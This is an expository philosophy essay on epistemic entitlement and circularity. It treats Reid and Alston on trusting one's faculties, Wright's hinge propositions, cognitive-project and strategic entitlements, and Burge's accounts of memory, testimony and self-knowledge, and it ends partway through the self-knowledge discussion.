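# Trusting one's own reasoning without evidence that it is reliable

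## Why reasoning cannot certify itself

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, have long struggled to explain why it is rational to rely on perception, memory and reasoning at all. The natural answer is that they are reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs they produce are true, but anyone who tries to show this has to use these same abilities. One response, found in theories of epistemic entitlement, is that a person may rely on certain basic ways of thinking without first having evidence that they work, so long as nothing counts sufficiently against them.

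Suppose a woman tests her memory by writing down in a diary what she had for dinner every evening for a month. At the end of the month she lists the thirty dinners from memory, checks the list against the diary, and finds that she got 26 right. This is a good test of her memory for dinners but not of memory in general, because she has to remember that the diary is hers, that she wrote each entry on the evening in question, and how the earlier comparisons came out. A friend who marked the list for her would have to rely on memory too.

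Logic has the same problem. Someone who doubts the rule "P; if P then Q; therefore Q" can draw up a truth table and find no line on which the premises are true and the conclusion false. But they then use the rule itself when they reason, "There is no such line; if there is no such line, the rule is valid; therefore the rule is valid."

### Reid's honest man and Alston's goldfinch

In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid took it as one of the first principles of human thought that our natural faculties for telling truth from error do not deceive us. He held that nobody could prove this to someone who demanded a proof, because following even a mathematical demonstration requires trusting those faculties. He thought that using reasoning to prove that reason is not deceptive was absurd in the same way as trying to settle whether a man is honest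 by asking him, since a liar would also say yes.

Reid was responding to Descartes, who had raised the doubt that some malignant being gave him his faculties to lead him astray. Descartes had tried to remove this doubt by proving that God exists and is no deceiver. Reid replied that if our faculties might deceive us elsewhere, they might also deceive us in that proof. He added that if we may trust them in the proof without evidence that they are reliable, we may as well trust them elsewhere.

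The comparison with the honest man is slightly too harsh, because questioning a liar sometimes exposes him. The American epistemologist William Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, pointed out that our faculties could have produced evidence against themselves. People might have remembered discovering truths which imply that memory is unreliable, or the science of perception might have found no regular connection between perceptual beliefs and the facts. Neither has happened, so our faculties have passed a test they could have failed, although passing it proves nothing to someone who doubts them.

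Reid also asked why some philosophers trust reason but not perception, when "they came both out of the same shop". Alston turns this into a dilemma. A sceptic who trusts no faculty has no basis for arguing, while one who exempts reason, or awareness of his own mind, is trusting something that he cannot defend without circularity either. This works against selective doubt, but it does not establish that any of the faculties is reliable, since treating them all alike is compatible with all of them being unreliable.

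The modern name for the problem comes from Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*. The simplest way to support the reliability of a source of belief is to look at its track record, so for sense perception one might argue:

1. At time 1, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ is true.
2. At time 2, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ is true.
3. (And so on through a large, well-chosen sample, in which, say, 97% of the beliefs turn out true.)
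4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

The problem is checking the clause "and p₁ is true" without relying on perception. Alston imagines a person who believes, from looking, that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The obvious way to check is to go and look. A camera could record the scene, but someone would have to look at the photograph. One might instead infer the goldfinch from an extremely good theory of ecology, much as astronomers inferred Neptune's position before anyone saw it, but both the theory and the local facts fed into it would rest on observations. Less direct arguments for the reliability of perception have the same problem. Perception does help people predict and control events, and different observers do mostly agree, but one has to look to find out that a prediction came true, and listen to find out that another observer agrees.

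None of these arguments is circular in the crude sense of having the reliability of perception as a premise. But a person can suppose himself entitled to the premises only if he already treats perception as reliable, at least in practice. Alston uses the term *epistemic circularity* for relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. He calls a source *basic* if any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability will use premises drawn from that source. He found it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, deduction and induction are all basic, but he did not claim to have proved it, and he left open that an argument from purely a priori premises might show that perception is reliable.

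Turning to science does not help. In *Epistemic Circularity*, a section of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga discusses Alston's work and considers a researcher who finds out what people think and then checks whether it is true. The researcher is also human and uses human faculties at both stages. Plantinga judges that Alston came about as close to establishing his conclusion about sense perception as philosophers ever come to establishing anything important.

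### What the circle damages, and the regress behind it

Alston did not reject the track-record argument. If a perceptual belief is justified whenever it rests on how things appear to the senses and the believer has no overriding reason against it, then the argument's premises can be justified before anyone has justified the claim that perception is reliable. The inference can then pass that justification on to the conclusion. But Alston concedes that the argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts the senses, since that person will doubt the premises too.

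A worse problem than lack of persuasive force is that the same argument is available to good and bad sources alike, so it can't help a person decide which to trust. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston admitted that one can defend crystal-ball gazing in just the same way: if it is reliable, then its record can show that it is.

Suppose someone refuses to rest on any belief until he has shown that he is justified in holding it. He offers a reason for the belief, then a reason for that reason, and seems to have three options. He can go on forever, return to something he has already used, or stop at something he has not supported. This is the *regress of justification*, a problem known since the ancient sceptics. Alston's work on circularity adds that going on forever is not a practical worry, because people have only a handful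 of sources of belief and soon run out of new ones. To show that he is justified in taking perception to be reliable, the inquirer cites particular perceptual beliefs. To show that he is justified in those, he cites a principle about when perceptual beliefs are justified. Showing that he is justified in the principle requires the reliability of perception, at least if, as Alston holds, such a principle can be true only when the beliefs it counts as justified are reliably true. The conclusion is now one of the premises, so the argument is logically circular.

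So no belief can have what Alston calls "full reflective justification". He did not infer that no belief is justified. A person can be justified in believing something without having justified it. For example, most people are justified in thinking a colleague is angry without being able to list the cues. The regress shows that the activity of justifying a belief has no end. Scepticism follows only if we add the premise that nobody is justified until that activity is complete.

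### Warrant, evidence, defeat, closure and transmission

Following the rest of the debate requires five terms, which the example of a carpenter measuring a desk can illustrate. A *warrant* is whatever makes it rational to accept a proposition, with or without evidence. A carpenter who has measured carefully has a warrant for accepting that the desk is 1.75 metres long. *Evidence* is something that supports the truth of the proposition, in this case the reading on the tape.

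A *defeater* is a consideration that removes or weakens a warrant. It can support the opposite conclusion, as when a second tape gives 1.60 metres, or discredit the source, as when the carpenter learns that his tape has stretched. A defeater of the second kind is hard to overcome by relying on the source it discredits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who comes to doubt her colour vision. That doubt undermines all her beliefs about colours, and she cannot restore them with a track-record argument that uses those same beliefs. A circular argument is therefore useless once somebody has a reason for doubt, even if it is harmless when nobody does.

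*Closure* is the principle that if someone has a warrant for one proposition and sees that it entails a second, she has a warrant for the second. If the carpenter has a warrant for "the desk is 1.75 metres long", he has one for "the desk is less than two metres long". Most philosophers find closure hard to deny, although Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick defended accounts on which the corresponding principle for knowledge fails.

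*Transmission* is more demanding. A warrant transmits across an inference when the inference gives the thinker a warrant for the conclusion that she did not need to have already. The carpenter gets a warrant in this way when he reasons that the desk will fit into a two-metre alcove. But he might also reason, "The tape reads 1.75 metres; the desk is 1.75 metres long; so the tape read correctly this time." If he has a warrant for both premises, he has one for the conclusion, so closure holds. But he learned the desk's length from the tape. If he needed a warrant for trusting the tape before he could learn anything from it, this inference cannot give him his first reason to trust it. (Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone repeats this reasoning with many desks and concludes that the tape is reliable.) One of the main disagreements among the theories below is whether he needed that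 prior warrant.

### Two sceptical patterns and the gap in both

Crispin Wright uses these ideas to analyse sceptical arguments in the first half of a two-part symposium, Wright and Davies (2004), *On Epistemic Entitlement*. He calls a proposition a *cornerstone* for a region of thought if, without a warrant for it, one could not rationally claim a warrant for any belief in the region. He thinks the best sceptical arguments first make a case that something we all accept is a cornerstone, then argue that we have no warrant for it. He finds two patterns in these arguments.

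The Cartesian pattern starts from a scenario in which the thinker is cut off from reality, such as a long and coherent dream. The cornerstone is "I am not dreaming now". The case against having a warrant for it runs as follows:

1. Whether I am dreaming is an empirical matter, so a warrant for thinking that I am not would have to be evidence from some empirical procedure.
2. Evidence from a procedure is no stronger than my independent grounds for thinking that I carried the procedure out properly. (The carpenter's reading is no better than his grounds for thinking that he held the tape straight.)
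3. I carried it out properly only if I carried it out at all, and did not merely dream that I did.
4. So the procedure can give me a warrant for "I am not dreaming" only if I already have one.

It follows that nobody can get such a warrant for the first time by running a test.

The Humean pattern, which does not involve dreaming, starts from David Hume's question of what entitles us to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. The inference from "all observed Fs are G" to "all Fs are G" seems reasonable only if we assume that nature contains many regularities, and the only apparent support for that assumption comes from inferences of the same type. Wright treats the assumption as part of the background against which the observed pattern counts as evidence for the generalisation. Adding it as a premise would not make the argument deductively valid, because nature could contain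 many regularities without this being one of them.

He then shows that the same structure turns up in several other places:

| Subject | Evidence (I) | Conclusion (II) | Background assumption (III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material world | My experience is just as if I have two hands | I have two hands | There is a material world |
| Other minds | Her behaviour and physical condition are just as if she is in pain | She is in pain | There are minds besides my own |
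| The past | I seem to remember that it rained yesterday | It rained yesterday | The world did not begin today, complete with traces of a longer history |

In each row, the sceptic argues, (II) can get support only from (I), and (I) supports (II) only for someone who already has a warrant for (III). Although (II) entails (III), the warrant for (II) does not transmit to (III), because one already needed a warrant for (III) to reach (II). One cannot, for example, work out that there is a material world from the fact that one has hands. If there is no other way to get a warrant for (III), there is no warrant for (II).

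One can resist this argument case by case. Some philosophers of perception hold that people are directly aware of their hands, so their belief that they have hands is not inferred from experience. Wright doubts that this reply works everywhere, because at any moment people are directly aware of only some of the things they can think about, and must rely on fallible inference for their opinions about the rest.

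Wright's main observation is that both patterns of argument establish less than the sceptic needs. The Cartesian argument concludes that nobody can acquire evidence that he is not dreaming, and the Humean argument concludes that nobody can acquire evidence for the background assumption without circularity. The sceptic needs to show that nobody has any *warrant* for the cornerstone, which follows only if every warrant consists in evidence. Similarly, asking Reid's honest man whether he is honest is a useless way to find out, but it does not follow that nobody may trust him.

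### Four ways to reply

Finding a gap in the sceptic's argument does not show that anything fills it. Philosophers respond in roughly four ways.

The sceptic insists that warrant requires evidence, and accepts that we therefore have no warrant for beliefs about the material world, other minds, the past or the future.

On the *liberal* view, a person needs no prior warrant for a presupposition such as "there is a material world", as long as she has no reason to doubt it. Her experience then gives her a warrant for believing that she has hands, and the sceptic was mistaken to demand more. Alston's principle about perceptual beliefs is liberal in this sense, and he has a good argument for it. Suppose an experience cannot justify a belief unless one is also justified in believing that such experiences are reliable. Then the experience and that second belief would seem to need a third belief,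 that the combination is reliable, and so on. The demand for further beliefs has to stop somewhere, and there seems to be no reason not to stop at the experience itself. The main problem with the liberal view is that it seems to make it too easy to learn that one's own faculties are reliable, as the crystal ball suggests.

The *conservative* view requires a prior warrant for the presupposition. This explains what is wrong with the carpenter who checks his tape against itself, but taken alone it leads to scepticism. If I need to know that a source is reliable before I can learn anything from it, and need to learn some truths before I can know that any source is reliable, then I can never start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as the ancient problem of the criterion. To avoid scepticism, a conservative has to say where the prior warrant comes from.

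Wright answers that question by proposing a kind of warrant, entitlement, that requires no evidence. He agrees with the conservative that we need a warrant for the cornerstones, and with the sceptic that we cannot get evidence for them. He admits that his proposal may seem like wishful thinking. Whether it is depends on which propositions qualify for entitlement, and on why they qualify when the crystal-gazer's do not.

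## Trusting the presuppositions of an inquiry

Wright starts his answer by noting that anyone who investigates one thing takes other things for granted, and would never reach a conclusion if she had to check them all first. He found this idea in *On Certainty*, rough notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the last eighteen months of his life.

Wittgenstein was responding to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who had listed things he claimed to know with certainty, such as that the earth had existed for many years. Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, takes Wittgenstein to agree that we are certain of these things but to deny that we know them. On this view, knowledge results from a completed investigation. People have investigated the shape and age of the earth, but nobody has investigated whether it existed during the last hundred years. A historian who studies the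 1950s takes it for granted that the earth existed then. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put."

Wright sorts Wittgenstein's examples into three groups. The first contains propositions that people protect from contrary evidence. If somebody counted thirteen satsumas, then seven bananas, then twenty-one pieces of fruit in a bowl that held only satsumas and bananas, nobody would conclude that 13 + 7 is sometimes 21. They would say that she had miscounted or that someone had slipped in another piece of fruit. The second contains propositions, such as a person's own name, that have so much evidence behind them that someone who doubted them could hardly trust any evidence. Wright calls the third group Proper Hinges. These include the propositions that the earth exists and that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them.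 Nothing would count as evidence against a Proper Hinge, and arguably nothing counts as evidence for one. Wittgenstein imagines hearing on the telephone from New York that a friend's young trees are in bud, and asks whether the call makes him any surer that the earth exists.

Some of Wittgenstein's remarks suggest an easy answer to the sceptic, which is that hinges are rules. The rules of chess make the game what it is, so it makes no sense to say that people have always played it wrongly, and perhaps nobody can be wrong about the hinges for the same reason. Wright objects that people can choose rules as they please only if an activity has no purpose that a bad rule could frustrate, and the purpose of inquiry is to find out what is true. If the world were only five minutes old, the rule of treating fossils and memories as traces of a long past would produce a vast number of false beliefs.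 So we still need an explanation of why it is rational to rely on the hinges. Wittgenstein held that well-founded beliefs rest on beliefs that have no foundation. He evidently did not think that this made them arbitrary, but he did not clearly explain why not.

### Counting the books

Hinges stay much the same from one inquiry to the next. Wright noticed that inquiries also depend on unchecked presuppositions that are peculiar to the occasion. In his half of the symposium by Wright and Davies, he imagines counting the books on a shelf in his office and getting 26. He is relying on his eyes and his memory, on having counted correctly, and on the books not popping in and out of existence while he counts. He could have his eyesight tested, but he would then have to trust his eyes when he read the optician's report. Checking the other items leads to the same difficulty:

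| The count presupposes that | He could check by | The check presupposes that |
|---|---|---|
| his eyes are working | having them tested | he reads the optician's report correctly |
| his memory kept the running total | counting again and comparing | he remembers, or wrote down, the first answer correctly |
| he counted each book once | asking a colleague to count | she counted the same shelf, and he hears her answer correctly |
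| no book appeared or vanished | filming the shelf | the camera ran throughout, and he sees the film as it is |

Saying that his eyes have always worked well does not help, because he would have to rely on his memory of how he found that out.

This seems to invite a new sceptical argument, that the answer "26" deserves no more confidence than the presuppositions behind it, which Wright has done nothing to justify. He replies that if every way of acquiring a warrant depends on something unchecked, then acquiring one cannot require checking everything. Inquiry always involves some risk, just as a cyclist takes a risk on the steering and the road surface whenever she sets out. He suggests replacing the sceptic's principle with a weaker one, that a warrant is no stronger than one's warrant for those presuppositions one has a specific reason to doubt. If he had been seeing double that morning,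 he would need to do something about his eyes before trusting the count, but without a specific reason for doubt he may trust it.

A sceptic could object that a standard may be correct even though nobody meets it. Wright's *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014) answers that this standard, which he calls the Evidential Ideal, is incoherent, because nobody can fit her beliefs to the evidence without first accepting something about what is evidence for what. He compares regretting this to regretting that not everyone can be at the front of a queue. But he also concedes that a person could meet the standard by giving up inquiry altogether, which suggests that it is useless rather than incoherent. Showing that it is useless may be enough for his argument, since a morality that forbade every action, in case some action did harm, would be a bad morality even if people could obey it by doing nothing.

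### Entitlement of cognitive project

Wright uses two technical terms to turn these thoughts into a definition. A *cognitive project* is a question together with a procedure for answering it. Looking out of the window to find out what the weather is like is one project, and reading the forecast in yesterday's newspaper to answer the same question is another.

A *presupposition* of a project is a condition that one cannot doubt in advance without doubting the worth of the project. (In 2014 he preferred the term "authenticity-condition", because it is disputed whether people presuppose all these things.) He also clarified that the doubt must count against the project whatever its result. Without that restriction, "there are 26 books on the shelf" might be a presupposition of the count that supported it, because someone who was sure there were 30 would distrust a count of 26.

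A person then has an *entitlement of cognitive project* to a presupposition P when:

1. she has no sufficient reason to believe that P is untrue; and
2. any attempt to justify P would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure than P, any attempt to justify those would rely on others, and so on without limit.

Wright also assumes that the project is worth attempting, either because we need its result or because we would gain if it succeeded and be no worse off if it failed.

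"I am not dreaming now" appears to meet both conditions. Wright has no reason to think that he is dreaming, and any test he ran would presuppose that he was awake to run it. The Cartesian sceptic used this second fact to argue that nobody has a warrant for thinking that he is awake, but in Wright's theory it helps explain why nobody needs evidence that he is awake. The entitlement also seems to cover more ordinary presuppositions, for example that one's faculties are working properly, that the circumstances suit them, and that the concepts in the question make sense.

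A lot depends on the phrase "no more secure", which Wright does not define. It presumably explains why the owner of a cheap bathroom scale is not entitled to take its accuracy for granted in an important matter. She can check it against a hospital's scale, whose accuracy is more secure. It is harder to say whether a person's eyesight is more or less secure than an optician's equipment, or how to rank memory against perception.

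### Dice and modal intuition

The theory would be worthless if it let people trust the presuppositions of every project. Wright considers someone who tries to predict the next day's winners at Newmarket by rolling a pair of dice for each horse and picking the highest scorers. This project presupposes that rolling dice is an effective way to predict races, and Wright has to explain why nobody is entitled to trust that it is.

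We have every reason to doubt that dice predict races, so condition 1 fails, but Wright thinks the failure of condition 2 is more fundamental. Anyone can gather evidence about the method by rolling the dice for a few hundred races and recording who wins. This test has presuppositions too, such as that the tester can read the dice and recognise the winner, but they are more secure than the presupposition that dice predict races. If they were not, the tester could not tell from a run of failed predictions whether the dice or her eyes were at fault. The same applies to a crystal-gazer who predicts things that other people can observe.

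However, some methods are the only way to learn about their subject matter. Wright's example is modal intuition, the apparent ability to see, without working it out from anything else, that something is possible, impossible or necessary. Most people find it obvious, for example, that there could have been one more planet. The American philosopher David Lewis held that such judgments are about other worlds, which are as real as ours but have no connection with it in space or time. If he was right, nobody can compare an intuition with the facts. A person whose intuitions are consistent with one another will have no reason to think them unreliable, and any attempt to check them would rely on more intuitions. She seems to meet both conditions, yet it would be surprising if that were enough to give her a right to believe in Lewis's worlds.

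Wright replies by distinguishing trust in a faculty from trust in a theory of what the faculty detects. A person may well be entitled to trust her basic sense of what is possible, but this does not entitle her to trust any account, including Lewis's, of the facts that make her judgments true.

This restriction protects the theory from Lewis's worlds, but it also limits what Wright can say to the Humean sceptic. "There is a material world" is a presupposition of looking out of the window, and like Lewis's theory it is a claim about what exists. Wright holds that it fails condition 2. One can begin to justify "my eyes are working now" and see that the justification will never end, but nobody knows how to begin justifying "there is a material world". So entitlement of cognitive project helps against a sceptic who asks how I know that my faculties are working now, but not against one who asks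 how I know that there is a material world for them to detect. A crystal-gazer who claims to see a spirit world that nobody else can observe is not entitled to trust that it exists, but so far the rest of us are no more entitled to trust that matter exists.

### Crusoe's fruit and Reichenbach's net

Wright also considers a kind of entitlement that depends on comparing what happens if we rely on something with what happens if we do not. He takes the idea from the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who used it to defend induction, and introduces it with a story. Crusoe is starving on his island, where he has failed to find any animals or fish to eat. There is plenty of luridly coloured fruit, but he does not recognise any of it, and the few visiting seabirds do not seem to eat it. He has no evidence that the fruit will feed him or even that it is safe. His options look like this:

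| | The fruit is nutritious | The fruit is not nutritious |
|---|---|---|
| Eat it | Survive | Die |
| Don't eat it | Die | Die |

Eating the fruit is a *dominant* strategy because it turns out better than the alternative in one column and no worse in the other. Crusoe should therefore eat it, even though nothing he knows makes it likely that the fruit is nutritious.

Reichenbach made the same point about induction in several parables, which Wright and Davies quote. A blind man lost in the mountains feels his way along a trail with his stick. The trail may lead to a precipice, but following it is his only chance of getting out. A fisherman casts his net into an unknown part of the ocean because he knows he will catch nothing otherwise. A doctor tells a gravely ill man that an operation may not save him, but that nothing else could. Reichenbach thinks this is enough to justify the operation.

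Wright sets out the corresponding argument for induction roughly as follows:

1. We need reliable expectations about the future if we are to live even moderately safe lives.
2. If nature is uniform, in the sense that it contains plenty of regularities, induction is the most effective way to get such expectations.
3. If nature is not uniform, no other method will do any better.
4. So induction is a dominant strategy for getting reliable expectations.
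5. We have no reason to believe that nature is not uniform.
6. So we are entitled to accept that it is.

He calls this a *strategic entitlement*. A person is strategically entitled to accept P when she has no sufficient reason to believe that P is untrue, and acting as if she had a justified belief in P is a dominant strategy. Crusoe's entitlement is contextual, since it lasts only as long as he needs food and cannot get it elsewhere. If Reichenbach's argument works, our entitlement to accept that nature is uniform is absolute, meaning the strategy is dominant in every context.

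Not every dominant action involves an entitlement of this kind. Suppose an insurer offers free travel insurance to every hundredth passenger at an airport. A passenger who doesn't mind giving her address has nothing to lose by taking the policy, and her heirs will benefit if the plane crashes. But she doesn't accept that the plane will crash by taking the policy, because if she acted as though she believed that, she would not board.

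If Reichenbach's argument succeeds, scientific method has a rational authority that reading entrails or tarot cards does not. Step 3 is probably its weakest. A world without uniformity could be chaotic in many different ways, and Wright asks how anyone can be sure in advance that no other method would succeed in any of them. One possible reply uses Reichenbach's idea that we can apply induction to methods as well as events. If a fortune-teller kept getting things right, an inductive reasoner could notice her record and start consulting her. This makes induction look safe, but people who had trusted her from the beginning would still have done better, so induction would not strictly dominate.

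Wright thinks another problem, from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, is perhaps the most serious. Call something "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The advice to rely on induction does not settle whether we should expect emeralds first examined after 2100 to be green or blue.

Wright tries the same form of argument on perception. If we can perceive the world, looking is the best way to find out where things are, and if we can't, none of our other capacities will do better. But this reasoning assumes that there is a material world to find our way around, so it might support relying on the senses but cannot support the claim that matter exists. A person could also accept it and still worry that she is dreaming and so not using her senses at the moment, however good they normally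 are.

### Why the attitude has to be trust

Crusoe can eat the fruit while seriously doubting that it is edible. People often act on assumptions they do not believe. A cautious driver may treat every other motorist as a dangerous fool, and a court has to treat the prisoner as innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. Wright argues that this attitude is too weak for the presuppositions of inquiry.

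In 2014 Wright illustrated the point with a doubtful tape measure. Suppose a woman needs to measure a table, but something has made her unsure whether her tape is accurate. She might reason that the tape will give her the right answer if it is accurate, and that if it isn't, she has no other way to get the right answer. This is a good reason to use the tape, but not to believe the measurement. She can treat the measurement as a working assumption, perhaps to order a tablecloth that she can return. But she can't rationally be confident of it while she is still unsure whether the tape is accurate.

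Similarly, someone who looks out of the window and seems to see snow cannot rationally believe that it is snowing if she is undecided about whether her eyes are working. She can work out what she should believe only by assuming that they are. Wright wants to show that people may hold ordinary beliefs about the weather, not merely act as though these were true. The entitlement must therefore be a right to *trust* the presupposition, that is, to accept it without doubt and without the evidence that belief would normally need. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* describes trust as weaker than belief, because evidence does not control it, but stronger than acting on an assumption, because the person is committed to the truth of what she trusts.

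Wright could have called this attitude belief, but he prefers to grant the sceptic that believing something without evidence is irrational. This affects the principle of closure. A person has evidence that she has hands, which entails that there is a material world, but for the material world itself she may have only an entitlement. In 2004 Wright accepted that closure fails for evidence, while maintaining that it holds for warrant, which includes both evidence and entitlement. (He also acknowledged a problem that he calls leaching, which is that if we merely trust the foundations, it may seem that we merely trust everything that rests on them.)

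Reichenbach's argument does not seem to provide a right to trust. Someone could follow it and use induction while expecting the worst, just as the woman could use her tape. In 2014 Wright proposed to repair the argument by making trust itself one of the options:

| | Nature is uniform | Nature is haphazard |
|---|---|---|
| Trust induction | Many true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |
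| Do not trust induction | Few true and useful beliefs, or many at the cost of incoherence | Few true and useful beliefs |

The person in the lower row is incoherent because they believe a method's results without trusting the method. If the entries are right, trusting induction is the dominant option.

A natural objection is that nobody can decide to trust something the way Crusoe decides to eat. Wright answers that we already trust induction, and the question is whether this trust is rational, not whether we chose it rationally. If it would be rational for a being who could choose its attitudes to choose trust, then trust is also rational for people who have it by nature or upbringing. This answers the objection, but the entitlement still depends on the benefits of trusting. Wright accepts that benefits are not enough, and also requires that trusting the proposition not compromise one's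 legitimate standards for accepting things. He thinks that trusting the presuppositions of inquiry meets this requirement, because there is no reflective inquiry without them.

Martin Davies, who wrote the other half of the 2004 symposium, thinks that Wright concedes too much to the sceptic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, a person with good reason to doubt that a material world exists would lose her warrant for believing that she has hands, but it does not follow that she needs a positive warrant for trusting that a material world exists. Davies suggests that she is entitled not to doubt the presupposition, or not to bother about it.

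This fits young children well, since they learn a great deal by looking and never consider whether their eyes are reliable. It fits less well when someone has to defend a claim. Wright imagines a visitor to a zoo who claims to know that the animals in front of her are zebras. If a friend asks, "So you're assuming that your eyes are working today?", she can't sensibly reply that she has no view. The natural answer is "Of course". Wright thinks that our intuitions are liberal about what it takes to have a warrant but conservative about what it takes to claim one. His own view is a form of conservatism, on which even a child needs a warrant for the presupposition that her eyes are working. But entitlement gives her that warrant without any effort, because it resembles a moral right, which people can have without knowing it. The child is within her rights in believing what she sees, and the adult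 can appeal to the same right when her friend questions her. This seems an advantage over Davies's proposal, at least if the aim is to answer a sceptic who challenges what people claim to know.

### Decisions, matter and other minds

A person can abandon a particular inquiry, but nobody can stop making decisions for long. Wright bases a further kind of entitlement on this fact. He calls P a *general presupposition of rational deliberation* if reflection alone shows that nobody can reach a sound decision in a given situation unless P holds there. An agent has an *entitlement of rational deliberation* to trust any such presupposition, as long as she has no reason to think it fails in her situation. She will often have to decide before she can gather evidence for it. And she cannot form reasoned beliefs about what would be best unless she trusts that the conditions for forming them well hold.

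One of these presuppositions is a modest amount of self-knowledge. A woman who is deciding whether to take a job in another city has to trust that she can identify the wishes and aims that bear on the choice. Another is that nature contains enough regularities, and this gives Wright a second defence of induction:

1. To choose between actions, a person needs true beliefs about what would happen if she did one thing or another.
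2. Such beliefs are true because of regularities in nature.
3. So she cannot deliberate effectively unless she presupposes that there are plenty of regularities.
4. She has no reason to doubt this, so she is entitled to trust it.
5. Wherever a regularity exists and people have accessible grounds for believing in it, there will be inductive or broadly scientific grounds, and we know of no more reliable sign.
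6. So it is rational for her to rely on inductive and scientific methods to find the regularities she needs.

This argument requires only that we don't know of a better method for a chaotic world, whereas Reichenbach's has to show that no other method could do better there. Step 5 is the doubtful part. In the symposium by Wright and Davies, Wright only supposes that someone could establish that step's claim about scientific grounds. If the argument works, it should also entitle people to accept that the world has a substantial past, since induction uses evidence from the past.

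This entitlement does not obviously extend to matter or other minds. A person could apparently weigh her options without thinking of the world as made of matter, or believing that anyone else has a mind. For these cases Wright suggests there may be an *entitlement of substance*, though he admits he has only the barest outline of an argument for it. The idea goes back to Kant, and Wright takes it from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. To think of experience as revealing an objective world, we have to think that things can exist while we are not perceiving them. They must then exist somewhere else, in some sense of "somewhere", and we need some conception of the kind of thing that could exist there. If everyone needs such a conception, perhaps each thinker is entitled to the one she has, provided it is coherent.

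This would permit people to trust that there is a material world, but it would not show that matter is a better choice than some rival conception, and it does not yet cover other minds. Wright himself asks what would then stop someone from claiming an entitlement to wood spirits, ectoplasm or gods. He returns to the general problem at the end of *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, asking what distinguishes genuine entitlements from prejudices and mere assumptions. He considers this perhaps the most serious challenge the theory still faces, and leaves it for another occasion.

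## Entitlement from the nature of perception, reasoning and concepts

Wright's entitlements are rights to trust propositions we take for granted in an inquiry, such as "my eyes are working". The American philosopher Tyler Burge uses the same word for a right to rely on a capacity, such as sight or memory, and so to hold the beliefs it produces. A four-year-old who sees a red ball under the table has a warrant for believing it is there, although she has never considered whether her eyes are working and could not argue that they are.

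Burge divides warrants into justifications, which involve reasons, and entitlements, which do not. Graham and Pedersen explain in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (2020) that Burge has a strict view of reasons, on which a reason is a proposition that helps to explain why a conclusion is worth believing. The clearest examples are the premises of an argument, but a proposition can also be a reason for itself, as when understanding "2 + 2 = 4" is enough to make it reasonable to accept. Burge originally required that the thinker be able to bring the reason consciously to mind. He dropped this requirement in 2013 because some reasoning may happen in parts of the mind that nobody can inspect, such as those that work out the grammar of a sentence.

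This is partly a matter of terminology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Casullo thinks Alston had already described much the same thing as entitlement and called it justification. We still need to know what makes it right to rely on a capacity if reasons do not, and Burge gives different answers for different capacities.

### Memory in a long proof

In *Content Preservation*, Burge (1993) starts from Descartes's view that a long mathematical deduction can give us demonstrative knowledge, even though we are more likely to make mistakes in it than in a simple intuition. Burge sets aside Descartes's claim that such knowledge is certain, but agrees that it is demonstrative and a priori, meaning that its warrant does not come from experience.

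If relying on memory in a proof required a premise about the memory's reliability, nobody could have a priori knowledge of anything that took more than a few lines to prove. Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma on page one and uses it on page nine, when she remembers the result but no longer has its proof in mind. If one of her premises were "I remember proving this, and my memory is usually right", her theorem would rest partly on an empirical claim about herself, so she would not know it a priori.

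Burge replies that memory here keeps an earlier step available for later use, together with whatever warrant the thinker had for it, and does not supply a premise. He calls this *purely preservative memory*. If the mathematician needed a new warrant for the lemma every time she used it, she could never finish a long argument. An extra premise about her memory would not help, because she would have to remember that premise too.

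According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge held that the force of a mathematician's warrant for a theorem does not depend on how reliable her memory is. This seems too generous. If her memory often changed plus signs to minus signs, we would hardly say that she knew the theorem just because she happened to remember this lemma correctly. But reliability could be a condition of her knowing the theorem without being part of the support for it. Similarly, she needs enough light to read her notes, but the proof does not include a premise about the light.

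Burge explains why the mathematician can prove things before anyone has determined whether memory is reliable. His argument does not show whether it is reliable, which is what the woman who checked her memory against a diary wanted to know.

### Believing what people say

In the same essay Burge defended the *Acceptance Principle*. Roughly, a person is entitled to accept what she understands another person to be presenting as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Suppose a stranger at a station tells a traveller that the York train leaves from platform 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives his argument in three steps:

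1. Speech and writing are signs of thought.
2. Thought is a sign of a rational source.
3. We can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

The traveller doesn't need to know this argument. It is meant to explain why she may take the stranger's word without first investigating his character.

One might object to step 3 that rational people lie when it suits them. A defender could reply that lying needs a special motive, and that evidence of such a motive would be a stronger reason not to believe the speaker. But this reply assumes that such motives are unusual, and whether they are seems to be an empirical question.

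At first Burge also thought that a listener could get a purely a priori warrant from another person's word. She would have to hear the words, but hearing them would no more support her belief than memory supports a theorem. He was impressed that her warrant could survive even when she misperceived the utterance. By 2013 he considered this view a large mistake. He kept the Acceptance Principle, but now thought that the warrant survives in such cases only because we presume so heavily that perception is reliable, so the listener's warrant is at least partly empirical.

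### Knowing one's own mind

Burge's *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996) discusses people's beliefs about their own beliefs. Some of these guarantee their own truth. For example, nobody can think "I am now thinking that water is wet" without making it true. Most do not, and a juror who says he believes the defendant is guilty could conceivably be wrong about what he believes.

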